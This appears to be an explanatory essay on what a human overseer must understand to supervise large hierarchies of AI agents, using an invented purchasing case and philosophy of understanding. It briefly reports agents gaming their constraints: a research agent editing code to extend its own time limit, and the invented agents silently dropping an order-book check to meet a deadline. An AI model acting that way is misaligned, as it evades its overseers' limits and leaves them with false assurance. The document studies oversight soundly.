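# What it takes to understand a large system of AI agents well enough to oversee it

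## What overseeing a hierarchy of AI agents involves

A human overseer's job is to notice when an AI system goes wrong and to correct, redirect or stop it. Laws, company policies and AI safety research all rely on overseers as a safeguard, and nearly all of them assume that the overseer understands the system. Philosophers disagree about what it means to understand something. They distinguish between knowing facts about a thing, understanding why something happened, and understanding a whole subject or system. One school, the interventionists, adds that understanding a system means being able to say what would change if some part of it changed. Which kind of understanding an overseer needs becomes a practical question when she can see only a small part of what the system does, and by 2026 companies were running such systems.

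### Agents that direct other agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps and using tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, whereas an agent works out its steps while it runs, so an overseer cannot inspect them in advance. Foster (2026) puts this difference at the centre of his account in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. Passi and Singh (2026), who studied the use of coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, say in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use agents let them judge how to do a task as well as carry it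 out.

In an agent hierarchy, some agents direct others, often over several levels, and delegate decisions along with the work. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, adopted a hierarchy after its agents failed to make progress without one. They had avoided difficult tasks and kept making small, safe changes. In the new system, planner agents explored the code, created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas, while worker agents carried out the tasks. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents worked at once on a single project and produced more than a million lines of code. According to The Decoder, one of these groups of agents saved about 1,000 changes an hour, or one every three or four seconds.

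OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a larger deployment in September, in which about 10,000 agents resolved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid motion. These were groups of agents that exchanged messages, so "hierarchy" would be too strong a word. People chose which versions of the problem to give to which groups, moved agents over from other problems when a related result looked promising, and used another AI system to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and in that time the agents sent 2.7 million messages. A person reading one message every ten seconds for all 88 hours would have read just over 1% of them.

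People could trust the result without reading them all because an AI model translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematics is unusual in allowing this kind of check. No program can certify that a company bought the right things at the right time, and in most work the overseer has to judge the process because she can't fully check the product.

### How much people review

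The best figures on human review come from software, because code repositories record who commented on what. A programmer or an agent proposes a change, called a pull request, and somebody accepts or rejects it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular public repositories. Of these, 84.0% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents, and people visibly took part in 15.9%. The true human share is probably higher, since a maintainer can read a change without commenting.

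There is evidence that more projects now review agents' code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in May 2025, 34% of public repositories with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without review, and that by February 2026 the share had dropped to 13%. Projects that skip reviews seem to do so selectively, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of their bug fixes. Anthropic's Claude Code team works in a similar way. Willison (2026), who interviewed two of its members in July, reports that an agent now lands 65% of the team's product pull requests, while people still review critical changes by hand. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, writing code rarely slows the team down any more, and the bottleneck is now verification, code review and security.

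People are sensibly rationing their attention. To do this well, someone has to judge which changes are critical before reading them, which already requires some understanding of the system.

Reading more of the agents' output does little to help an overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They call this approval fatigue. A system of several agents can also fail in a way that a single agent cannot, because one agent may not pass on information that another needs, or may not ask for information that another has. Passi and Singh point out that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its overseer grows complacent.

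### The purchasing case

One example will serve throughout. It is an invention, and so are all its numbers.

A company buys its supplies through 1,111 AI agents on four levels: one at the top, then 10, then 100, then 1,000. Each agent above the bottom level directs 10 others. Every agent makes 500 decisions a day, such as which supplier to use, how many boxes to order, or whether to wait for a better quote, so together they make 555,500. One person oversees them. She reads 200 decisions a day, which takes six hours and forty minutes at two minutes each, so she sees 0.036% of what the agents decide. The company would need 2,778 people working at her pace to read every decision.

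One week, the number of duplicate orders doubles, and the company pays twice for the same gloves and printer toner. An agent on the second level of the hierarchy has shortened a deadline for the agents below it. To meet it, those agents have stopped checking the order book, where they would have found that another agent had already bought the item. No agent has crashed, and each order is reasonable on its own.

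She probably wouldn't catch this by reading decisions. Suppose that in a normal week one decision in 500 produces a duplicate. Over five days she reads 1,000 decisions, so she can expect to see two duplicates in a normal week and four in the bad week. But about one normal week in seven will have four or more by chance, so seeing four would give her little reason for alarm. She would find even these only if she looked up every order she read in the order book, because a duplicate looks like any other order until someone compares it with its twin. The decision that started the trouble, the shortened deadline, was one of 555,500 entries that day, and her chance of reading it was about 1 in 2,800. Counting duplicates across the whole order book would reveal the doubling at once, but not its cause.

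The ratio of agents to people is plausible. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, had been managing a few hundred agents on the morning of a talk, and that he manages thousands or tens of thousands on some days. The shortcut is plausible too. Passi and Singh recall an incident at Sakana AI in which a research agent ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit, instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have. Agents have also done real purchasing, on a very small scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) retells Anthropic's trials of a vending machine run by its model Claude, which bought stock and set prices. A later version put a second agent over the first as "CEO". Results improved in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than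 1,000 dollars, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

Live fish are easy to notice. The purchasing case is about the sort of fault that isn't.

### What the law and the theories ask of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs, watch for anomalies, and resist automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They should also be able to intervene, and to reverse, override or disregard what the system produces. This list covers understanding what the system can do and where it fails, but not why it took a particular action, which an overseer who finds an anomaly will want to know. Mitchell and colleagues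 also complain that governance frameworks barely address whether anyone can realistically meet such requirements at each decision point.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. In June the Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay, and the obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, they will not apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but that a system counts as high-risk only if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent hierarchy that decided on university applications would count as high-risk, but one that buys toner probably would not.

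The Act leaves open what makes oversight effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from its purpose, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and derive four conditions that the overseer has to meet:

- Causal power: some action open to her makes a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing doesn't count.
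- Epistemic access: she has sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it through. Attention belongs here too, and a person who watches over a fleet of self-driving cars on which nothing ever happens may lose it out of sheer boredom.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

On one account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

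In the purchasing case, effective oversight depends almost entirely on epistemic access, because the overseer can already reset a deadline or halt a branch of the hierarchy, is awake, and means well. Sterz and colleagues list what she may need to know, which includes what the system is doing, what state it is in, its risks and benefits, how she can influence it, what effects each intervention would have, and which of those effects are most desirable. She can look up some of this, such as how many orders went out on Tuesday. But facts about past orders, however many she has, are not enough on their own to predict what would happen if she restored the old deadline.

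They hold that she doesn't need perfect knowledge, only enough to achieve her objectives. That is hard to dispute, but it defines "enough" by whether she succeeds, so before the duplicates appeared, nobody could have used it to find out whether she knew enough.

A second tradition comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics objected that a person "in the loop" may control nothing important. This debate led to a demand for *meaningful* human control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed that demand into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes both conditions.

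Tracking is a condition on the system, which includes the people, rules and institutions around the machine. The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Writers in this tradition count goals, plans, norms and values as "reasons". The purchasing company had a good reason not to buy the same gloves twice, and for months its agents responded to that reason by checking the order book. Tracking failed when they stopped checking, because their orders no longer depended on that reason.

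The tracing condition requires that at least one person can both understand what the system is capable of and appreciate her own moral responsibility for what it does. Giving someone the title is not enough. Kozlovski notes that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, declaring the safety driver responsible could not have satisfied the condition. The person needs training for the role, and the system has to give her a workable way to act on it.

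Kozlovski asks whether understanding a system's capabilities means knowing how it typically behaves or requires expert knowledge of its inner logic. He notes that the theory is deliberately vague on this point so that designers can adapt it to different settings. This vagueness is a problem in the purchasing case, because an overseer who knew only how the agents typically behave would have expected them to check the order book, as they had for months, and would have been wrong in the one week when it mattered.

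The most recent of the frameworks is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervening, and it is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper describes a task layer, which contains the AI system, the people who work with it and the rules they work under, and an oversight layer around it. The oversight layer often has to be split into at least three: real-time oversight, where someone stops or changes single outputs before they do harm; systemic oversight, where someone watches behaviour over many tasks and redesigns or retrains the system; and compliance oversight, where someone enforces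 regulations and contracts.

In the purchasing case, reading 200 decisions a day was an attempt at real-time oversight. It could hardly have worked, because no single order was wrong on its own. The fault was in an arrangement between levels. Finding and fixing it is systemic work, which relies on counts, comparisons and the instructions passed from one level to the next.

Gaube and colleagues would also object to relying on a single overseer. They expect oversight to be spread over several people and several layers of an organisation, and they warn that a bad design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Passi and Singh make the same point about users who are blamed for failures that arose elsewhere. The objection is fair, but starting with a single overseer makes it easier to ask what a person has to understand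 before asking how several people might share that understanding.

### Five duties

All of these texts call for understanding or knowledge, and they attach it to different things. Article 14 and the tracing condition attach it to what the system can do. Sterz and colleagues include the effects of possible interventions. For Gaube and colleagues, the overseer needs the understanding to recognise when she must act. It helps to turn the question round and ask what the overseer has to get done. Five duties come out of the texts:

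1. Notice trouble. The overseer has to see that duplicate orders have doubled, or at least that something has changed. Every one of the frameworks asks for this in some form.
2. Find its cause. She has to get from the doubling to the shortened deadline, and to rule out other explanations, such as a supplier that confirms every order twice. The frameworks say least about this step, yet systemic repair can't start without it. Passi and Singh come closest with what they call post-hoc auditing, the work of reconstructing what happened after an agent has acted.
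3. Choose a correction. She could restore the old deadline, make the order-book check compulsory, or halt the whole branch. The old deadline may bring late deliveries back. Halting the branch idles 111 agents, most of whose orders are fine.
4. Set rules in advance. Before anything goes wrong, she decides which agents may change a deadline and which checks no agent may drop. Passi and Singh call this steering, and it belongs to what other writers call anticipatory oversight.
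5. Answer for the outcome. When the finance director asks why the company paid twice, she owes an explanation and perhaps an apology.

The duty to answer depends on the other duties more than it may seem. Kozlovski discusses an example by Kevin Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a personnel manager, turns down an applicant on a hiring system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see its reasoning and has good grounds to trust it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not accountable for the discrimination, because he could not know enough about what he was doing. If that is right, a company cannot make someone accountable just by naming them in an organisation chart. An overseer who cannot find out about the deadline is in Herbert's position, even if her contract says she is accountable.

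The duties also call for different amounts of insight. A rising count is enough to notice trouble, but not to choose between a longer deadline and a compulsory check. Researchers have only begun to measure how well people understand the agents they run, and to measure it they have to decide which of three things they are looking for. The overseer *knows that* duplicate orders doubled this week if they did and she learned it from a reliable count. She *understands why* they doubled if she can connect the shortened deadline to the missing check, and the missing check to the second box of gloves. She *understands the system* if she sees how deadlines, checks and levels of agents depend on one another, well enough to handle a fault she has never met.

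## Knowing facts and understanding why something happened

Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is the case, for example that it is raining, that Vienna is the capital of Austria, or that duplicate orders doubled last week. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has good grounds for believing it. Knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know what is false. It can also take very little effort to acquire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who learns that it is raining by opening her eyes, but has no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Belief, truth and good grounds all apply to one proposition at a time, so a person can know a fact while connecting it to almost nothing else.

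The overseer in the purchasing case has a lot of knowledge like this, such as the doubled count on her dashboard. Suppose the dashboard also lists the cause as "shortened deadline, second level", and the engineers who built it did their work properly. Then she knows the cause too. But if she is afraid to restore the old deadline, she doesn't know what else to do. She can't tell whether an extra half hour would be enough, whether she could keep the short deadline and change something else, or whether the branch that buys laboratory chemicals is about to have the same trouble.

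### The boy and the fire chief

Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* retells Duncan Pritchard's example of the same gap. A family comes home to find that its house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy believes him, and the chief is a reliable source, so the boy knows that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard denies that the boy understands why the house burned down, because the boy "has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire".

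An overseer may likewise have no conception of how a deadline could make anyone buy the same gloves twice.

Not everyone accepts the verdict. Grimm wonders whether the boy grasps the chief's sentence well enough to believe it. If he doesn't, he doesn't know the cause either. Paulina Sliwa thinks the boy does understand, but very little. Still, most writers on the subject agree that the boy lacks something his parents have, though they disagree about what it is.

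Alison Hills thinks he lacks a set of abilities. In one of her examples, a person learns from a trustworthy authority that eating meat is wrong because of the way modern farms make animals suffer. Someone then asks this person about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, and she can't answer, because she has been given the right reason but can't apply it to a new case.

### Hills's six abilities

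Hills calls what is missing *cognitive control*. Philosophers often say that understanding involves *grasping* a connection as well as believing that it exists, and her account is an attempt to make that metaphor precise: when you grasp how two things are related, you can work with the relation. To understand why duplicates doubled, the overseer has to believe that they doubled and believe the right reason for it. In suitable circumstances she must also be able to do six things, which Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, sets out in full. Applied to the purchasing case, they are:

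1. Follow someone else's explanation. An engineer tells her that the agents ran short of time and stopped checking the order book, and she can see how that leads to a second box of gloves.
2. Explain it in her own words. She can tell the finance director why the company paid twice without reading out the engineer's message.
3. Draw the conclusion from the reason. If she had learned on Monday that the agents had stopped checking the order book, she would have expected more duplicates before anyone counted them.
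4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. In another branch the deadline stays the same but each agent gets twice as much work. She expects duplicates there too, because those agents will also run out of time.
5. Give the right explanation when she has only the result. She starts from the doubled count and gets to the skipped check and the deadline behind it.
6. Give the right explanation of a similar result. Next month the agents order from a supplier whose contract has lapsed. She suspects that they have dropped another check, and looks for whatever has squeezed their time.

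Inferring the skipped check from the duplicates is much harder than predicting the duplicates from the skipped check, because the overseer would also see a doubled count if a supplier confirmed every order twice, or if the order book had been offline on Tuesday. A person could easily have the third ability and lack the fifth, which an overseer needs whenever she has to find the cause of a fault. She needs the fourth to choose a correction or write a rule for a branch where nothing has gone wrong yet.

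Hills also cites language as evidence that understanding why is distinct from knowing why. French has one phrase for knowing why (*je sais pourquoi*) and another for understanding why (*je comprends pourquoi*), and German, Russian, Hebrew, Danish and Irish make a similar distinction. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. That seems right, since two phrases can refer to different degrees of the same thing.

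### Whether understanding is only more knowledge

That is roughly what Hills's opponents believe. Aristotle held that to understand why something is so is to know its cause, and most philosophers of science have followed him. Peter Lipton wrote that understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes", not a kind of superknowledge. On this view, called reductionism, the boy's parents understand the fire better than he does because they also know that bad wiring gets hot and that hot wires can set a wall on fire.

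Khalifa's first-pass version of the view, in *EMU Defended*, is that a person understands why something happened if and only if she knows that some particular thing explains it. He divides this knowledge into three parts: knowing that the thing to be explained is true, that the thing that explains it is true, and that a particular link between them is the correct one. The boy has the first two, but he knows at most that there is some link.

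Mark Newman had objected with a case about flying. One person has learned by rote that a difference in air pressure above and below the wing explains why an aeroplane stays up, but has no answer when asked about a hang-glider. A second person can see how the explanation applies to hang-gliders too. Newman thinks the second person has a skill, and that knowing more facts would not amount to having it. Khalifa replies first that the second person knows more. She has a second explanation, for hang-gliders, and probably a more detailed idea of the link. His second reply is that knowledge itself requires ability. To know a correct explanation, a person must be able to tell it from incorrect ones, for instance by running experiments or by comparing how simple and how broad the rival explanations are. He says that understanding involves no abilities beyond these.

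Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, makes a similar case by going through Hills's list item by item. She finds no ability on it that requires a special kind of know-how, like a potter's ability to centre clay on a wheel, which nobody acquires from instructional videos alone. On her account, following an explanation is comprehending sentences, which anyone does when learning a fact from somebody else, and giving an explanation is answering a question. Drawing a conclusion from evidence produces ordinary knowledge, as when a good detective works out which sources to trust. The abilities that deal with similar cases look more demanding, but Sullivan treats them as a condition on all knowledge, because someone who knows a thing would also have got it right in slightly different circumstances. She concludes only that the abilities give no reason to deny that understanding is propositional knowledge.

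Morita replies that Sullivan has confused the abilities a person uses to get knowledge with the abilities she has once she understands. His example is Alice, who reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia is a polar molecule because of its pyramid shape. She knows this because she has good reason to trust the book. But when she learns that a water molecule is bent, she can't work out that water is polar too. She got her knowledge by using her ability to pick a good textbook, and that ability doesn't help her reason about water.

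Xingming Hu has a better argument for the reductionists. Suppose a child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but can't follow when someone asks what would have happened if she hadn't. She doesn't know that the push moved it. So knowing a cause already requires being able to answer some what-if questions, an ability that was supposed to distinguish understanding from knowledge. Morita accepts this for simple questions, but says that a child who can answer them does so because she understands what a cause is. Anyone who understands that much can say of any cause that without it, other things being equal, the effect would not have happened. He thinks that harder questions are different. Alice could know everything she read about ammonia's shape and polarity and still be unable to say what would happen if the molecule were a flat triangle.

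The purchasing case has questions of both sorts. An overseer who has only the line on her dashboard can say that duplicates would not have doubled if the deadline had not been shortened. She could make the same kind of claim about any system, as long as someone told her the cause. But she has no basis for predicting what would happen if the deadline stayed short and every agent had to check the order book before placing an order.

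On Khalifa's account, the overseer falls short because she doesn't know that the agents skipped the check to save time. If she knew that, she could answer that duplicates would fall back to normal. The reductionists are right that she needs this fact, which is easy to overlook in discussions of grasping. Even the cleverest overseer could not work out from the deadline and the count that the agents had dropped this check and not some other.

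But the answer is incomplete. If the agents have to make the check and still have too little time, they will miss the deadline or drop something else, perhaps the comparison of prices. Nobody told her this, so she has to work it out by combining things she knows. Khalifa could reply that she needs a more detailed link, one that covers what agents do when they are short of time. That may be right, but Khalifa could give the same reply for every question she fails, and someone could in principle learn each new sentence by rote, as Newman's first person learned about the wing.

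Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, supports this point with an example from mathematics. A teacher can tell a student that a proof explains a theorem, then that the key to the proof is that one number is divisible by another, and so on through every step. The student can accept all of it on trust and still not see how the steps fit together or why the theorem holds. Grimm nevertheless counts understanding as knowledge. In the later paper with the house fire, he explains how by comparing two people who know that 207 + 86 = 293. One has it from a calculator, and the other sees that the sum could not come out any other way. Both have knowledge, but the second person first grasps a relation between the numbers and then accepts the sentence that states it. He thinks knowledge of causes comes in the same two kinds. This makes him hard to classify, and Hannon lists him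 with the reductionists while Sullivan lists him with their opponents.

For a company that employs overseers, the dispute is about what to spend money on. The company should buy better logs if an overseer lacks facts, and train her if she can't use the facts she has. The duplicate orders suggest that it may have to do both, starting with the logs. Both sides would judge an overseer in much the same way, by whether she can answer questions that nobody has already answered for her. They agree that understanding comes in degrees, and Morita admits that he can't say exactly how hard the questions have to be.

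Understanding why something happened can also be easy. Lawler (2017), in *Understanding why, knowing why, and cognitive achievements*, argues that some causal connections are very simple, and so disputes Pritchard's claim that such understanding is always a substantial achievement. If somebody had deleted the order book on Monday, the overseer probably wouldn't need all six abilities to understand Tuesday's duplicates.

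### Being right by luck

An overseer can also be wrong about whether she understands. Grimm's 2006 paper gives the example of a refrigerator. You open it, find it dark and warm, notice that it is unplugged, and conclude that this is why it stopped. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and someone then pulled out the plug for fear of fire. Your mistaken conclusion feels just like understanding. Linda Zagzebski had claimed that nobody can understand something without understanding that she understands it. The refrigerator case is a good reason to doubt that, at least where the thing to be understood is out in the world. Similarly, if the overseer finds the shortened deadline and stops looking, when the real cause is a supplier confirming every order twice, she will be just as satisfied as if she were right.

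Now suppose she is right, but only by luck. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true and well grounded and still be true only by accident. Suppose you look across a field, see what looks like a sheep, and believe there is a sheep in the field. The animal you see is a dog, but there happens to be a sheep elsewhere in the field, hidden behind a hedge. Most philosophers say you don't know there is a sheep in the field. If you could still *understand* something when you were right only by luck, understanding would not be a kind of knowledge.

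Jonathan Kvanvig thinks you can understand why something happened without knowing the facts that explain it. In his example, someone reads a book about why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything in the book is correct and she sees how it fits together, but she has correct information only by luck. Kvanvig says she understands why the Comanches dominated, even though she doesn't know the facts in the book. He thinks knowledge depends on where her beliefs came from, while understanding requires only that they are true and that she sees how they are connected.

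His example leaves open where the luck comes in, which Pritchard thinks matters. Grimm (2009) describes the distinction in *Understanding*. With *Gettier luck*, something goes wrong between the belief and the fact, as with the dog and the sheep. The Comanche book would be an example if its author had done no research and happened to get everything right. With *environmental luck*, nothing goes wrong between the belief and the fact, but the surroundings could easily have misled the person. The standard example is a driver who looks at a real barn in a district where nearly all the other "barns" are painted fronts. The book would be an example if its author were a careful scholar and every other book on the shelf were full of errors. Pritchard holds that environmental luck rules out knowledge but not understanding, while Gettier luck rules out both.

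Both kinds of luck could happen to the overseer. Say that she has twelve logs of the bad week, that eleven are misleading, and that she happens to open the accurate one. Perhaps the software behind it recorded what the agents did, while the other eleven recorders had gone out of step. That is environmental luck. Or perhaps it too had lost contact with the agents and filled the gap with a stock story about tight deadlines and skipped checks, which happened to be true. That is Gettier luck. She reads it, follows it and can answer questions about it. The three philosophers disagree about what she has:

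| | A sound log among bad ones | A log that is right by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | She understands but doesn't know | She understands but doesn't know |
| Pritchard | She understands but doesn't know | Neither |
| Grimm | Both or neither, depending on the details | Neither |

On the accidental log, Grimm argues that someone who makes up a book about the Comanches doesn't understand them, so it is hard to see how a reader could come to understand them from it. For the sound log, he borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria, and only one of the books has it right. Asked which child knows the capital, people tend to pick the one who read "Vienna", even though that child found the right book by luck. If the child had already read and believed twenty books of false capitals, people would be more reluctant to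 say the child knows, and Grimm thinks they would be equally reluctant to say that a reader in that position understands anything. Judgments about knowledge and understanding change together, so the cases give no reason to separate the two.

Another of his examples is closer to an overseer's work. Becky watches a blacksmith hit a chestnut with his hammer. The chestnut bursts, and she concludes that the blow burst it. She is right, but only because the blacksmith forgot to heat the anvil today. Normally he heats it and times his swing so that the hammer only grazes the nut just as the heat bursts it, so on any other day she would have been wrong. An overseer who blames deadlines whenever duplicates rise is in the same position in a week when a deadline really is the cause.

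Kvanvig's view has some appeal if all that matters is this week's fault. The overseer makes the check compulsory and the duplicates stop, however she came by the right story. But she will have another fault to deal with next month and will probably open the same log. It will help her again if it was sound, but if it was right by accident, it will most likely mislead her, and her earlier success will make her trust it. So a company has to care where her explanations come from, even if Kvanvig is right about the word "understand". In the 2009 paper, Grimm adds that know-how also seems compatible with luck. If Paul can fix a computer, we say that he knows how to, no matter how he learned. Understanding could then depend partly on luck and still be a kind of knowledge.

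Hannon discusses two further attempts to show that someone can understand why something is so without knowing why. In Hills's case, a student has worked out correctly why Napoleon was a great general. A teacher she has every reason to trust tells her, out of mere dislike, that he wasn't one, and she ignores the teacher. Hills says that the student understands but doesn't know, because she dismissed evidence she ought to have taken seriously. Hannon doesn't share the intuition, and Hills herself admits that "you understand why, but you don't know why" sounds wrong. In Daniel Wilkenfeld's case, an investigator has worked out in detail how failed O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A cover-up then exposes him to so much false evidence that he is only about 30% confident in his explanation. Wilkenfeld says that he still understands why the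 shuttle exploded. Hannon objects that, if asked, the investigator would give a different cause or say that he didn't understand it. The objection applies with more force to an overseer. If an engineer has persuaded her that there is only a 30% chance that the skipped check is the cause, she will spend the week on the supplier's confirmations while the company keeps paying twice.

### A proof that a computer has checked

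Computer-checked mathematics gives a clear example of knowing that something is true without understanding why, because the checking leaves almost no chance that a belief in the result is right by luck. In November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem is about computers that answer a yes-or-no question by reading parts of some data. It implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't do this with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

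The proof comes with a certificate from Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI's agents also used. Anyone who trusts Lean and has checked that the formal statement matches the conjecture can know that the theorem holds without reading the argument. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who made the conjecture, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

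Part of the reason the theorem matters for computers was clear long before anyone could prove it, and it gives an idea of what those experts have that the certificate lacks. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit that noticeably influences its value. An ordinary computer can read that bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat the process with the polynomial that remains. After a moderate number of reads, the remaining polynomial is nearly constant for most inputs, and the computer can report its value as the answer.

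Someone who has followed this can explain why the result holds only for *most* inputs, which the certificate doesn't show. The procedure may fail on a few inputs, and somebody could choose a problem in which only those few ever occur. Quantum computers do have exponential advantages on some problems with a hidden pattern of this kind. To understand why an influential bit must always exist, she also has to work through the new proof. Even this may not be enough, since mathematicians distinguish proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it.

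A mathematician can often use a theorem after seeing only a certificate that it has been proved, without understanding why it is true, because the theorem will stay true. A dashboard gives an overseer similar assurance about a system of agents, but that assurance may no longer hold once someone changes the system.

### Finding the cause in agents' logs

An overseer who wants to know why something went wrong starts with the logs, and researchers have tried to get AI models to read them for her. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, named this problem *automated failure attribution*. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. For each failure, people marked which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned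 the failure into a success.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the agent and the step using three methods. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first decisive error, or repeatedly halved the log and chose the half it thought contained the error. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, among the strongest available at the time, did not do well enough to be useful.

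A later method, from *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025), did much better by having the model infer why an agent acted as it did, propose the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On logs from automatically built teams of agents, it found the right step in 47.46% of cases, compared with 16.67% for the paper's baseline. On the harder logs from hand-designed teams, it found the right step in 29.31% of cases, compared with 12.07%. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so today's figures are probably higher.

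The purchasing case is harder than these tests in two ways. First, each test log covers a single task by a small team, and the reader knows from the start that the task failed. The overseer has a day's decisions from the whole hierarchy, with none marked as a failure. Second, no single step was decisive, because the agent that shortened the deadline may have had a good reason, and the agents below it dropped the check many times.

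Even a tool with a perfect score, one that always found the right agent and step, would leave her some way short of what Hills asks for. It would give her a line like the one on her dashboard, "shortened deadline, second level", and she would know this the way the boy knows about the wiring. She would still have to work out what the deadline did to the agents below, and whether the branch that buys laboratory chemicals is next.

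## Understanding a whole system

Even with a complete explanation of the bad week, the overseer might not know whether the branch that buys laboratory chemicals is next. To know that, she has to understand how the purchasing system works. Philosophers call this *objectual* understanding, because the verb takes an object ("she understands the purchasing system") and not a clause that begins with "why". Jonathan Kvanvig set out the distinction in 2003, and his examples, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, were understanding the presidency, the president, and politics. The grammar is only a rough guide, since "she understands his action" may mean only that she understands why he did it (Baumberger 2011, *Types of understanding*).

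Understanding a system requires grasping more connections than understanding a single event does, and they run in more directions. In Baumberger's example, someone can understand why temperatures have risen by tracing the rise to greenhouse gases. To understand global warming, she also has to see what effects it will have, how it relates to deforestation and the ozone layer, how far temperatures will probably rise, and how the changes will differ between regions. In the purchasing case, an overseer who understands why duplicates doubled can trace one chain, from the deadline to the missing check to the second box of gloves. If she understands the system, she can also say what else the deadline affects and which agents rely on the order book. She could know every important fact and still be unable to do this if she didn't know how the facts were related.

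### Beliefs that hang together

Kvanvig holds that a person who understands a subject has grasped the "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships" among her pieces of information. Beliefs cohere when they support and explain one another. Catherine Elgin also describes what a person understands as a comprehensive and coherent body of information. Kvanvig allows false beliefs only at the edges of a subject, while Elgin thinks some central ones can also be false.

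A list of facts is not enough for understanding because the facts must also fit together, but false beliefs can fit together too. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs may do so very well, and Stephen Grimm calls this "subjective understanding", which doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true. An overseer could explain the doubled count, the double payments and the absence of any crash by supposing that a supplier confirms every order twice. She might believe this until she looked up which agents had placed the second orders.

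The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that coherence holds between the contents of beliefs, while many philosophers think that we grasp connections in the world. John Greco distinguishes the *object* of understanding from its *vehicle*, which is what we use to understand the object. For example, people usually use a map of Manhattan as a vehicle for understanding the layout of the streets, which is the object. An overseer's beliefs can likewise be a vehicle for understanding the agents if the connections between her beliefs match the connections between the agents, but coherence can't guarantee that match.

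### Measuring how much someone understands

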